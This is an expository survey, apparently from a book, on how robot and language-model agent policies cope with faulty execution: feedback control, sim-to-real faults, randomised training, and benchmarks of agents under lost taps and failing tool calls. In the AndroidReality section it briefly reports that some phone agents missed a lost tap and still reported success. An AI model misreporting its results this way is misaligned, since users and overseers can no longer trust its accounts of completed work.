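Between a fixed list and a full policy lies a fixed list with simple corrections. The robot follows a planned path and adjusts each command in proportion to its deviation from that path:

u_t = ū_t + K_t (x_t − x̄_t)

Here ū_t and x̄_t are the planned command and state, x_t is the measured state, and K_t sets the strength of the correction. In *On the Search for Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Parunandi and colleagues (2020) argue that this control law is nearly as good as the best possible policy when the noise is small.

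Wang and colleagues compare two policies on the same noisy system, one optimal for that system and the other optimal for the system without noise. If σ is the size of the noise, the expected cost of each policy is a series in even powers of σ. They prove that the σ⁰ and σ² terms are the same for both policies, so the difference in expected cost is of order σ⁴, and halving the noise makes it about sixteen times smaller.

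The simple correction above keeps only the linear part of the second policy. Deviations from the path are about as large as σ, so leaving out the quadratic part changes a command by about σ². Near an optimum, the loss from an error in the command is proportional to the square of the error, so this loss is again of order σ⁴. Leaving out all the corrections changes the commands by about σ and causes a loss of order σ², so most of the benefit of feedback comes from the linear part.

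Suppose a robot is meant to drive in a straight line, and random errors push it sideways by about 1 centimetre per step. With no feedback, it is typically 10 centimetres off after 100 steps. If it corrects half of its measured deviation at each step, the typical error stays at about 1.2 centimetres.

The proof assumes small Gaussian noise, short time steps and smooth dynamics that are linear in the command. It also assumes that the cost function is quadratic in the command and that the robot measures its full state. Wang and colleagues also have the robot plan a new path whenever it strays too far from the old one.

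Trembles do not fit these assumptions, because lowering ε makes them rarer but no smaller, whereas lowering σ shrinks every disturbance. A single tremble may throw the robot so far off the path that a linear correction no longer works. The fourth-order result therefore supports simple feedback for motors that are always slightly inaccurate. If a motor occasionally does something completely different, replanning after the tremble matters more than the linear correction.

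### Working without cameras

Papers on robot hands sometimes describe a policy as blind when it lacks only a camera. Kowalski, Li and Lee (2026), in *VE2VF*, trained a robot arm to insert pegs, gears and plugs without vision. The finished policy is still closed-loop, because ten times a second it receives measurements of the gripper's position and speed and of the forces and torques on it.

The arm's "teacher" policy first trained for 40 minutes with two cameras and all the other sensors, while a person corrected it when necessary. A "student" policy without cameras then trained for 10 minutes, both imitating the teacher and learning from its own attempts.

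Kowalski and colleagues tested each method ten times on each of 14 tasks. Three were the training tasks, and three were the same tasks with stray objects in view and the assumed target position off by 5 to 8 millimetres. The other eight used new sockets.

| Method | Training tasks | Disturbed tasks | New tasks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of one demonstration, open loop | 23/30 | 8/30 | 19/80 | 35.7% |
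| Teacher with cameras | 30/30 | 18/30 | 0/80 | 34.3% |
| Student without cameras | 30/30 | 30/30 | 73/80 | 95.0% |

The open-loop method adapts a single recorded movement to each new target position and cannot respond if that position is wrong. Its success rate fell from 77 to 27 per cent under disturbance. The student sometimes missed a USB socket and slipped off its surface, but tried again and got the plug in.

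The gap between 35.7 and 95.0 per cent reflects training as well as touch, because the student had 50 minutes of training and the open-loop method had one demonstration. A fairer comparison is with a student trained in the same way that could sense only its position. That student also succeeded in all 30 attempts at the training tasks, but in only 17 of 30 when the target was slightly out of place. The student that also had speed and force readings succeeded in all 30 attempts with the displaced target.

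## From simulator to hardware: which slips and faults the model can express

The learned walking policy in the last section lost almost all of its speed when it moved from simulation to a real robot, a loss engineers call the sim-to-real gap. Adding trembles to the simulator is an easy way to prepare a policy for imperfect hardware, but many hardware faults do not behave like trembles, and the method does not prepare the policy for those.

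### The mixture test

Let P(s' | s, b) be the simulator's transition law and T(s' | s, a) the real machine's. The real machine is a trembling version of the simulator, at tremble rate ε, exactly when every state s and command a has nonnegative weights G(b | s, a) that sum to one and satisfy

T(s' | s, a) = Σ_b G(b | s, a) P(s' | s, b) for every s'

G(a | s, a) ≥ 1 − ε

For the model to fit, the real outcome distribution of a command must be a mixture of the simulated outcome distributions of the available actions, with a weight of at least 1 − ε on the commanded one. If the states and actions are finite, a linear program can find the largest possible weight on the commanded action, and one minus that weight is the smallest tremble rate that fits. The same weights must also reproduce the rewards. For example, a wheel that spins without moving the robot drains the battery, whereas "stay" may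 carry no penalty.

Two quick checks identify most faults the model cannot express. The real machine must reach only states that some available action can reach in the simulator, and T(s' | s, a) must be at least (1 − ε) P(s' | s, a) for every s'. These checks are sufficient if each simulated action has a single fixed result. Otherwise, the relative probabilities of an action's results also matter. Suppose a simulated "hold" keeps a part still and a simulated "tilt" sends it left or right with equal probability. On the real machine, "hold" lets the part slide left 5 per cent of the time and never right. Both checks pass at ε = 0.05, but the model cannot express this fault because any mixture of "hold" and "tilt" sends the part right as often as left.

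Measured positions never exactly match simulated ones, so an engineer has to group outcomes first, for instance by grid cell or by whether the part is still in the gripper. One reliable observation of an outcome that no action could produce is then enough to reject the model. Accepting it takes more trials, because even 300 trials of one command in one state without such an outcome show only, with 95 per cent confidence, that its probability is below 1 per cent.

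### Six faults

| Fault | Could an available action have had this result? | Does the commanded action usually run? | Tremble? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheels sometimes slip and the robot stays put | Only if "stay" is an action | Yes | Yes, given "stay" |
| Gripper sometimes drops an object | Only if the robot could have released it there | Yes | Depends on the action list |
| Motor always delivers 90% of its torque | Yes, if torque is adjustable | No | No |
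| Motor always runs backwards | Yes, if it can run both ways | No | No |
| Every command takes effect late | Yes | Only if it matches the earlier command | No |
| Camera sometimes misreads the position | Yes | Always | Not an actuation fault |

The model cannot express a slip that moves the robot half a cell, even if the action set includes "stay", because choosing randomly between staying and moving whole cells never leaves the robot between two cells.

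Whether the model can express a gripper dropping its object depends on how finely the designer divides the task into actions. If the arm receives a command at every moment and "open gripper" is one of them, a drop in mid-movement has the same result as "open gripper" at that moment. The block-moving arm of Yu and colleagues has no such command, since each of its actions takes a block to a named location. A designer could add "lose grip" as an action that the robot can suffer but never command. With additions like this, the model can express any rare fault, as long as the machine matches the simulator the rest of the time. The bound on a fixed policy's lost value still holds, because it doesn't depend on where a tremble leads, but the proof that regret never exceeds this loss no longer works, because it requires replacement actions that the robot could have commanded.

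The model cannot express the weak motor exactly, because the torque is wrong on every step and the commanded action therefore has weight zero. Even if the motor has only the settings "full" and "off", a steady 90 per cent is not a mixture of them. A channel that runs "off" on 10 per cent of "full" commands has the right average. Over 100 steps it delivers 90 units of push instead of 100, give or take about 3. This tremble can approximate the weak motor when only the total matters, but it adds jerks that the real motor does not have.

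The reversed motor has a tremble rate of 1. An engineer who knows about the reversal can correct it completely by swapping the two commands. A motor that reversed at random on 5 per cent of steps would have an ordinary tremble with ε = 0.05.

With a delay of three steps, the robot executes the command the policy issued three steps ago. The current state and command then don't determine the probabilities of the next state, so there is no transition law T to test. Adding the three pending commands to the state restores the Markov property and provides a T, but with four actions it multiplies the number of states by 64, and the newest command still has no immediate effect. Sticky actions are a milder case because most new commands run on time.

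A camera error passes the test with ε = 0 because the motors do exactly what the policy commands, but the policy commands the right action for the wrong place. A tremble can still describe the result for one fixed policy. If the camera misreads with probability at most 0.02 at each step, whatever happened before, a policy that uses only the current reading takes its intended action with probability at least 0.98. Its worst-case value at ε = 0.02 is then a valid guarantee. This guarantee does not hold if the camera is always 5 centimetres off. Planning is also harder than with a fixed channel, because the wrong actions depend on the policy.

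### Errors that come in runs

The mixture test checks each step separately, so a fault can pass it and still not fit the model. An execution channel draws each tremble independently of earlier ones, given the state and the command, but worn gears and icy floors cause several errors in succession.

Two motors can each err on 1 per cent of steps, one independently and the other in bursts of ten steps. In a 100-step run, the independent motor makes at least one error 63 per cent of the time, and the bursty motor only about 10 per cent of the time. If a single error wrecks the robot, the bursty motor is safer. If the robot can recover from up to three errors in a row, the independent motor is safer, because it makes four in a row in about one run in a million, compared with about one run in ten for the bursty motor.

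The model can in principle represent ice at a known place, because G may depend on the state, but the tremble rate must then be high enough for the iciest cell. To represent wear or intermittent ice, the state would have to record these hidden conditions. Each of the bursty motor's errors has a 90 per cent chance of being followed by another, so a guarantee for ε = 0.01 does not apply if the state omits the motor's condition.

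Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Execution in Robotic Manipulation with Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, tested robot policies against one such run of errors. At a random moment in each simulated episode, they replaced the robot's action with random noise for five consecutive steps. Without changing the original policy, they also trained a manager that monitors recent movements and intervenes when they look wrong. The manager can let the policy continue, return the arm to a good position from the last 15 steps, return it to a contact-free position from the last 30 steps, or restart the task, which counts as a failure. The table gives success rates on the longest tasks in LIBERO, a manipulation benchmark.

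| Policy | Alone, no burst | Alone, burst | With manager, no burst | With manager, burst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 54.0% | 33.4% | 74.5% | 67.6% |
| π₀ | 81.0% | 33.8% | 90.6% | 79.5% |
| π₀.₅ | 92.4% | 40.2% | 95.2% | 87.2% |
| Diffusion Policy | 50.5% | 30.5% | 72.4% | 60.5% |

The burst lowered the policies' performance by 20 to 52 percentage points without the manager and by 7 to 12 with it. The experiment included no test with five errors scattered through the episode, so it does not show how much of the drop came from the errors occurring together.

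### Reversed motors that a policy can correct

A fault that fails the test may be harmless if the robot can identify it. Zhang, Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *BAPR*, reversed three of the six motors of a simulated HalfCheetah, switching to a different set of three every 250 steps. The controller had to work out which of four known patterns was active.

The method trains a single policy for one fixed pattern. After every step, a separate network uses the robot's movement to estimate which motor signals acted on it. The program compares these signals with the command to find the most likely pattern, then flips the signs of the next command to match. The table compares average returns over ten training runs.

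| Controller | Return with switching patterns |
|---|---|
| One policy, no correction | 340 |
| One policy, pattern inferred | 3,297 |
| One policy, true pattern given | 3,422 |
| Soft actor-critic trained on all patterns | 2,287 |

The program identified the pattern correctly on 98.55 per cent of steps, and typically recognised a new pattern within three steps of a switch. Each policy trained for 8.4 million steps, but the network that infers the pattern needed extra training data labelled with the true pattern.

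The method's average lead over soft actor-critic was 1,010, with a 95 per cent interval from 392 to 1,628, but the method won only seven of ten runs and so failed the preregistered test, which required at least eight. In a second study on Reacher, a simulated two-joint arm, the researchers gave an ordinary learner the same information about the active pattern. Flipping the commands directly still did better in all five runs, with an average return of −6.8 against −14.4.

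Correction works so well here because changing a command's sign never requires more torque than the motor can produce. For the motor that delivers 90 per cent of the commanded torque, multiplying every command by 1.11 cancels the fault only until the command reaches its limit, so correction cannot recover the top tenth of the torque range.

### Rare large errors and constant small ones

Noise can also fail the test and do little damage. In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) trained HalfCheetah with a recovery controller that takes over whenever the robot leaves a safe region. They added Gaussian noise to every action of both controllers and trained ten new policies at each noise level.

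| Standard deviation of the noise | Reward | Falls during training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,609 | 164 |
| 0.05 | 4,212 | 182 |
| 0.10 | 2,813 | 388 |
| 0.20 | 1,863 | 1,659 |

The keep condition fails in all three noisy rows, but the difference between the first two rows is within the variation between training runs. At 0.20, the noise was about as large as the recovery controller's actions, and learning collapsed.

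In *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure*, Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2025) tested both a true tremble and sensor noise. A simulated robot with 64 distance sensors learned to reach goals from its own successful and failed attempts. In one set of runs, a uniformly random action replaced the chosen one with probability 2.5, 5 or 7.5 per cent. In the other, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2.5, 5 or 7.5 per cent disturbed every sensor reading. The noise was present in both training and testing.

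They report that action replacement did more damage "at matched levels", and that at 7.5 per cent the robot barely improved under either kind of noise. But the levels match only in number. A replacement probability of 2.5 per cent leaves 39 of every 40 actions unchanged, while the sensor noise alters all 64 readings at every step. A different choice of scale could make either kind look worse, so an engineer can't use the comparison to decide whether to buy a better motor or a better sensor.

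The poor result at 7.5 per cent is more informative, because uniform replacement at that rate shrinks the gap in value between two actions by only 7.5 per cent at any one step. A tremble rate that barely affects the choice between two commands can still make a learner perform poorly, since it has to find its way through many steps and learn from data with many unintended actions.

### A table-game robot that obeys its commands and misses the ball

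*KlaskTron* (Ramachandran, Schulz and colleagues, 2026) describes a real robot whose motors follow the policy's commands almost exactly, yet the result is still wrong. The robot is built for Klask, a game in which each player moves a striker across a board with a magnet underneath. Its motors move the magnets in response to commands for speed and direction.

The paper treats how faithfully the motors execute commands and how much the magnetic coupling slips as separate properties of the machine. The motors follow the commanded speed with a typical error of 0.013 metres per second, for commands of up to 0.4 metres per second. But the striker lags behind its magnet by about 0.4 centimetres whenever the direction changes. Stopping the striker from 0.5 metres per second takes 77 milliseconds and 2 centimetres, and reaching the same speed in the opposite direction takes a further 111 milliseconds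 and 7 centimetres. The policy often chose the right direction but missed the ball by 0.5 to 1.5 centimetres. It won one game in ten against a recreational player.

This slip is not a tremble, because it happens at every change of direction and its size depends on the magnet's position relative to the striker, which the policy does not observe. Lowering the motors' error rate would not remove it.

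The researchers first trained policies with an idealised motor model and randomly varied physics, but these policies failed immediately on the machine. They then recorded the real motors (for about 12 or 23 minutes; the paper gives both figures) and trained a small network to predict the next speed from the last ten steps. Policies trained in the simulator with this network worked on the machine without further training, even without randomised physics.

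Ramachandran and colleagues conclude that an accurate motor model matters more for this robot than randomised physics. That is plausible, but the randomisation they list covers friction, the bounciness of collisions and the mass of the ball, none of which changes how a motor responds to a command. The experiment shows that varying these quantities does not help, but it does not show whether varying the motors' delay and strength would have been enough.

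### Randomised physics

Training on varied simulators is usually called domain randomisation. At the start of each episode, the program draws masses, frictions, delays or motor strengths from set ranges and keeps them fixed until the episode ends. Training aims for a policy with a high average reward over all the draws.

The fixed draw is the main difference from a tremble, and it can make a fault easier to handle. Suppose a robot has to move exactly 1 metre, and its motor moves it either 0.8 or 1.2 times the commanded distance. The robot commands 1 metre and moves 0.8. If the factor is fixed, a policy with memory can infer it, command 0.25 metres and arrive exactly. If the motor draws a new factor at each step, the policy can do no better than command about 0.2 metres and end up 4 centimetres off on average. Training only with independent noise does not reward a policy for learning the first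 strategy.

The ranges are hard to choose. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) warn in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* that very broad randomisation can include situations no policy could solve, which makes training less stable and the result worse. If the ranges are too narrow, the real machine may lie outside them.

### Random forces

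Force injection replaces the list of uncertain parameters with random pushes on the simulated robot or the objects it handles. A push can move an object that no motor touches, so it can produce outcomes that no mixture of the robot's actions could. Pushes can also represent errors in the simulator's physics. For example, a robot that is 10 per cent heavier than its model accelerates as if a force of about 9 per cent of the motor's force were holding it back.

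That missing force always opposes the motor, however, so it is not random. Over 100 steps, a steady push of size c adds up to 100c, whereas independent random pushes with standard deviation c mostly cancel and typically total 10c. To prepare a policy for a steady error, the designer has to make the random forces much larger or hold each one for many steps.

Despite this weakness, simple random forces have worked well on hardware. *Crossing the Gap* (Valassakis, Ding and Johns, 2020) compared several transfer methods on real robot tasks. Injecting random forces worked as well as randomising the simulator's physical parameters or using a network with memory to adapt during the task.

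In Kim and Sreenath's simulated quadrotor test, by contrast, training with randomised physics led to fewer crashes than training against an adversary's forces. The heavier load and longer cable in that test are lasting changes in the physics, which may explain the difference, but there were too few flights to be sure.

### Estimating the disturbance while the robot runs

A policy trained on many possible faults must itself infer which one is present. In *DiAReL*, Malmir, Josifovski and colleagues (2023) instead give the policy an estimate of the disturbance. They trained a network in an undisturbed simulator to infer from recent positions which command produced a movement. On the real robot, the difference between the inferred command and the actual one is the estimate.

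The task was to move two joints of an industrial arm to a target and hold it there. Training varied the delay up to 0.3 seconds, or 15 control steps. It also limited how quickly the motors could respond and added disturbances whose average stayed fixed throughout an episode. One policy received only the five basic measurements. A second also received its last 15 commands, and a third received the measurements and the last 15 disturbance estimates. With two joints, each addition raises the number of inputs from 5 to 35.

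The list of past commands is enough, in theory, to make a delayed problem an MDP again, but the policies that used it learned more slowly and did worse within 10 million training steps. The policies with disturbance estimates held the target most steadily, both in simulation and on the real arm, after a second round of training with constant disturbances. Malmir and colleagues suggest that the estimates are easier to learn from because they are small and centred near zero.

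A conventional controller that uses the arm's known geometry beat every learned policy when there was no disturbance. Under a constant disturbance, it was much less steady than the policies with estimates because it had no way to correct a persistent error.

Robots that follow written instructions using camera images can also receive feedback about their last command. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) tests such feedback with a program that sometimes replaces the policy's proposed action with one that looks safer. In 172 simulated fetching tasks, the researchers multiplied each movement by a random factor with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. They either drew a new factor at every step or kept one for each type of movement throughout the episode. In one version, the program also received how far the robot was told to move and how far it moved.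 Higher cost means more, or more serious, safety violations.

| Movement error | Success without feedback | Success with feedback | Cost without feedback | Cost with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.9% | 59.3% | 3.15 | 3.53 |
| New factor each step | 54.9% | 56.1% | 3.79 | 3.37 |
| Fixed for the episode | 55.2% | 55.2% | 4.27 | 3.92 |

Feedback lowered the cost by an average of 0.39 across the two kinds of error. The 95 per cent interval runs from a reduction of 1.21 to an increase of 0.28, so the experiment does not establish a safety benefit.

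The table shows no sign that feedback helps most when the factor is fixed, even though the last movement then predicts the next. A likely reason is that the program treats a movement as too long or too short only when it is off by more than 20 per cent. That threshold is two standard deviations, and about one draw in 22 exceeds it. The program reacts to collisions and failed movements, but it mostly ignores the steady 5 or 10 per cent errors that it could have learned to correct.

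### Arguments for and against simple noise

One reason to add random trembles or forces to a simulator is that the designer sets only one number and does not need to know which part of the machine will fail. Even a small amount of noise stops a policy from depending on perfect execution, as the memorised Atari sequences did. Noise also puts the robot in situations it would otherwise never practise. Shani and colleagues showed that, if the replacement actions are uniformly random, a policy optimised for one tremble rate does at least as well at any lower rate.

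The case against training with noise is that the policy learns to tolerate faults when it may need to correct for them. A policy trained on random action replacements learns to keep away from the edge, but not to push 11 per cent harder when a motor is weak or to send the opposite command when one is reversed. A robot that takes a longer route to avoid random sideways steps also gains nothing if its real fault is a delay. Adding more noise does not solve this, because learning broke down at the higher levels in both of the noise experiments above. In the tests by Zubia and colleagues, the amount of noise also did not predict which robots could cope with changed physics.

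I would not put the two kinds of fault in competition.

It makes sense to treat faults according to how long they last. Those that pass the mixture test and occur independently can be modeled as random noise at the measured rate, while those that persist should be measured or estimated. The table-game robot and the reversed motors both support this approach to persistent faults, although the table-game comparison does not include success rates.

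An engineer can test any policy before deployment, however it was produced, against faults that no execution channel describes. Curcio and colleagues draw random scenarios, each with a starting state and a sequence of disturbances, which could include a jam or a burst of errors. If the policy fails in one, they add that scenario to the training set and train again. If 299 fresh scenarios in a row contain no failure, the engineer can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure probability is below 1 per cent. On a simulated quadrotor, this procedure verified a region of starting states 224 times as large as the one a conventional mathematical proof could certify.

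The certificate holds only for disturbances drawn from the simulator's distribution. If the table-game robot's simulator left out the lag between magnet and striker, a policy could pass every simulated scenario and still miss the ball on the real robot.

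## Software agents whose taps and tool calls misfire

A language-model agent's commands, like a robot's, can fail to have their intended effect. The agent uses a model like the one behind ChatGPT to read text or screenshots and respond with actions. Some agents tap on a phone screen, while others make tool calls, which are structured requests to another program, such as a flight search or an email server. Most benchmarks run these agents in environments where every tap registers and every server responds, which corresponds to the nominal MDP.

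*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing agents the way roboticists test robots. A tester wraps the clean benchmark in a layer that disturbs one part of the MDP at a time (observation, action, transition or reward) and measures how far success falls.

For robots, the action category includes motors that carry out commands imperfectly, but for software agents it covers decoy tools that resemble the right one. Picking a decoy is a bad choice rather than a tremble, because the system runs exactly what the agent chose.

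### Which misfires are trembles

| Misfire | What runs | Tremble? |
|---|---|---|
| A tap lands on the wrong button | Another available action | Yes |
| The phone ignores a tap | Nothing | Yes, if "wait" is an action |
| The phone freezes for several steps | Nothing, several times in a row | No |
| A tool call times out | Nothing, or the commanded action | No |
| A tool returns false data | The commanded action | No |

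A timeout fails the mixture test even if the call never ran, because choosing to wait would not produce an error message. If the call ran but its reply was lost, the error is in the observation. Returning false data is also an observation error, like a camera misreading a position.

A misplaced tap counts as a tremble if the error occurs after the agent issues its command. In *Reflection with Action-Induced Visual Differences for Desktop GUI Agents* (2026), the agent describes the button to click, and a separate model converts the description into screen coordinates. If that model picks the wrong spot, "click Save" can run as "click Delete", which is a tremble. Other agents output the coordinates themselves, and the phone taps exactly there, so a miss is the policy's own error.

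### AgentRobustBench: 22 ways to disturb a tool call

*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 199 short tasks, each with a known correct tool call. Its 22 perturbation types are based on published studies and on bug reports from widely used agent software. One report describes an agent that hung indefinitely because its software set no time limit on replies.

The table gives the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over the models.

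| Component | What changes | Average fall | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Typos and reworded text | 3 | 1 to 5 |
| Action | Decoy tools, some with the same name | 15 | −1 to 20 |
| Transition | The first call returns an error | 29 | 17 to 58 |
| Reward | Misleading names, costs and response times | 41 | 32 to 51 |

All four types of perturbation change only what the agent reads, so none is strictly a tremble. This includes the reward perturbations, which add a tool whose name suggests it is cheap or fast. The models often chose that tool even though its description listed a higher cost.

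Larger models were not reliably more robust. The 32-billion-parameter version of LoopTool lost more performance than the 8-billion version under both transition and reward perturbations. The only closed model in the test was OpenAI's o4-mini, from 2025, so the results don't show how the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

Because the first call always fails, the transition figure measures what happens after an error, not how often errors occur. If 1 per cent of real calls failed, a 29-point fall would average out to only about 0.3 points on a one-call task. Errors have more chances to occur in longer tasks, as on the slippery grid.

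The scoring also rewards retrying after all six errors, including one where the call is refused because the login details are invalid or expired. Repeating that call would not help an agent in real use, yet it earns full credit, and an agent that reports the problem to the user instead earns none.

### Training on randomised perturbations

Zhou and colleagues then trained a 3-billion-parameter model with domain randomisation. They replaced the clean examples in an existing training recipe with ones whose observations, tools or reward-related labels had been perturbed. They left out runtime errors to test whether robustness would extend to them.

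Average accuracy under perturbation rose from 40.4 to 46.3 per cent, with no significant change on clean tasks. Reward perturbations lowered accuracy by 33.1 points, down from 45.0, and transition errors lowered it by 23.1 points, down from 31.5. Decoy tools lowered accuracy as much as before.

The model improved on runtime errors mostly because it learned to try again. The original model failed 808 times after an error, and in 380 of those cases it made no second call. After the new training, it failed 702 times and made no second call in about 240 of those cases, but it made about 34 more wrong calls.

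*Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) did include faulty tool replies in training, along with confusing users. Training starts without noise, and the program adds more once the success rates in clean and noisy runs differ by less than 5 points. At most half the runs are noisy. Compared with the same training method without noise, average success on six groups of noisy test tasks rose from 22.1 to 25.9 per cent for a model with 8 billion parameters, and from 27.5 to 32.1 per cent for one with 32 billion. The training and test noise were of similar kinds, so this experiment gives weaker evidence about unfamiliar faults than that of Zhou and colleagues.

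### Lost taps and frozen phones

*AndroidReality* (Liu, Da and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to an execution channel. It adds faults to AndroidWorld, a set of 116 tasks on a simulated Android phone, and gives each task one of 24 perturbations. Its action perturbations change the mapping from intended to executed action. The phone loses an action with probability 0.08, or delays it by 1.5 seconds with probability 0.15. It may also freeze, hang until the agent restarts the app, or jump to the home screen.

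With these action faults, success fell from 42.9 to 30.4 per cent for GUI-Owl-1.5-4B and from 50.0 to 30.4 per cent for the 8-billion-parameter version. Judging from these percentages, only 28 tasks had an action fault, so each task accounts for 3.6 percentage points. Across all kinds of perturbation, the eight agents lost between 13 and 36 points.

For most agents, though not for these two, action faults did the least harm of the three classes tested (the others were changed screens and unexpected pop-ups). Liu, Da and colleagues attribute this to the agents' habit of repeating any action that doesn't change the screen. If a task needs ten taps and the phone loses each with probability 0.08, an agent that notices and repeats lost taps finishes after about 10.9 taps on average. An agent that never notices them gets all ten through only 43 per cent of the time. The test allowed 20 times as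 many steps as a person needs, so agents could retry with almost no penalty.

Some agents failed to notice a lost tap, carried on with their plan, and reported success even though the screen had never advanced.

Freezes are harder to overcome than single lost taps because the errors occur consecutively, as in the bursty motor. Freezes lowered average success across six agents from 69.4 to 47.2 per cent and were the only action fault among the three most harmful perturbations.

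The agents tapped the wrong element mainly because the display had changed, for example when the screen was rotated. They aimed at a button's usual position, missed, and sometimes repeated the same tap dozens of times. Retrying this way repeated the error, whereas a second attempt would probably have succeeded if the misses had been independent trembles.

A check before each action tests whether the agent is stuck, whether its last action worked, whether a pop-up is in the way, and whether the agent is still on task. The check reduced failures from 60 to 50 with perturbations and from 44 to 35 without them, so most of the benefit may not be specific to the injected faults.

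### Tools that return bad replies

In *AgentNoiseBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) disturbed the replies that tools send back. A reply could be an error, or it could be incomplete, false, misleading or padded with irrelevant material. On customer-service tasks from the τ²-bench benchmark, all 25 model versions did worse with this tool noise, by 13 to 31 percentage points (22 on average). GPT-5.2 fell from 81 to 61 per cent, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet with extended reasoning fell from 73 to 57. Errors did the most damage of the five types.

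The types of tool failure come from logs of real use, but a language model wrote the noise, following instructions that the researchers had tuned to hurt a strong reference agent's performance as much as possible while leaving the task solvable. The scores therefore reflect performance under difficult noise rather than under the failures a deployed agent typically encounters.

### Allowing a large loss with small probability

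Compressing a trained model causes a different kind of disturbance. Companies often do this to make the model cheaper to run, for example by storing its weights less precisely or by pruning, which means deleting parts of the network. In *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization*, Wang, Li and colleagues (September 2026) give a definition that concerns how much an agent's performance may vary under such changes.

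Let ξ be a random change to the network, no larger than a set size, and let J(ξ) be the agent's expected return after that change. J̄ is the average of J(ξ) over all the changes. The agent is robust with tolerance τ and failure probability β if

Pr[ J(ξ) ≥ J̄ − τ ] ≥ 1 − β

A stricter version, called uniform robustness, requires J(ξ) ≥ J̄ − τ for every allowed change.

Suppose 95 per cent of the changes leave the agent with a success rate of 0.8 and the other 5 per cent reduce it to zero, for an average of 0.76. With τ = 0.1 and β = 0.05, the agent counts as robust, although its success rate is zero in the worst case. The worst-case guarantee for simulated robots, by contrast, sets a floor on the average return under every allowed channel.

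The definition also measures losses relative to the average perturbed return instead of the clean return. An agent that succeeds 90 per cent of the time when intact and 10 per cent of the time after any change satisfies even the uniform version with τ = 0. An engineer therefore needs to know J̄ as well.

Compressing a network perturbs its policy, so the agent may choose a different action, but the environment still executes the action chosen. The change persists, so the agent can make the same mistake whenever it returns to the same state. The earlier bound on lost value still applies if, in every state, the action probabilities of the original and compressed networks are within total variation distance ε of each other.

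The training method, SPrPO, adds random noise inside the network while the agent learns, with less where performance is most sensitive to it. The table shows success rates on WebShop, a simulated online shop, for a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Change after training | No noise in training | Equal noise everywhere | SPrPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.0% | 50.6% | 60.0% |
| Random noise inside the network | 18.7% | 17.9% | 30.1% |
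| 20% of internal channels removed | 2.3% | 0.3% | 12.4% |
| Weights stored with six bits | 45.2% | 39.8% | 55.7% |

SPrPO did best in every row, but it still lost most of its success when 20 per cent of the channels were missing. Equal noise did worse than no noise. The accompanying theorem shows that suitable updates lead to a robust policy, but it assumes that returns under the starting policy vary very little. By Chebyshev's inequality, such a policy already meets the definition of robustness, so the theorem shows only that training can preserve robustness that already exists.

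### Errors that an agent can retry, and actions it cannot undo

Software has an advantage over most motors, because a failed call often returns an error message. If the message is reliable and repeating the call does no harm, failures only cause delays, as with the robot arm that could undo every mistake.

However, the message may not be reliable. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) includes a warning to agents that a call may have taken effect even though it timed out. Suppose an agent sends 1,000 emails, 2 per cent of the calls time out, and half of those emails went out anyway. An agent that always retries sends about 10 duplicates, and one that never retries leaves about 10 recipients without an email.

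Checking before retrying can prevent both errors. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026), agents that retried without checking often repeated actions that had already succeeded, and adding a check significantly reduced duplicates in every setting tested. But one simulated service in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* takes up to three minutes to list a new post, so an agent that checks too soon may post twice. An idempotency key, a label that lets the server recognise and ignore a repeated request, is safer, but only one of the four social platforms in that test supports such keys.

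Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that only 0.8 per cent of 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents, or about 8,000, took an irreversible action, such as emailing a customer. Anthropic's own model classified the calls, and nearly half came from software engineering, where changes are often easy to undo. The share could be much higher for an agent that manages payments or correspondence.

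### Real errors and injected ones

Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, built tests from mistakes that agents had made. They collected about 1,500 runs by 12 agents on desktop computer tasks, and experts located the step at which failed runs went wrong. Each of the 1,216 test cases replays such a mistake, then lets an agent take over either immediately or up to five steps later. Qwen3-VL-Plus completed 55.1 per cent of the tasks when it took over immediately and 33.5 per cent when it took over five steps later. Planning errors were much harder to recover from than low-level errors such as misplaced clicks, so a test that injects only mis-taps would leave out the harder kind.

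| Work | Source of the errors | How often they occur |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Injected, modelled on bug reports and studies | Set by the researchers |
| Liu, Da and colleagues | Injected phone faults | Set by the researchers |
| Wang, Chen and colleagues | Written by a language model, types taken from logs | Set by the researchers |
| Wang, Li and colleagues | Deliberate changes to the network | Set by the researchers |
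| Bu and colleagues | Agents' own mistakes, replayed | One in every test case |
| Anthropic | Real use | Counts irreversible actions, not errors |

None of these studies measures how often taps or calls misfire in ordinary use. An engineer who wants a value for ε has to estimate it from their own system's logs, counting calls that succeeded but returned an error message separately from calls that never ran.
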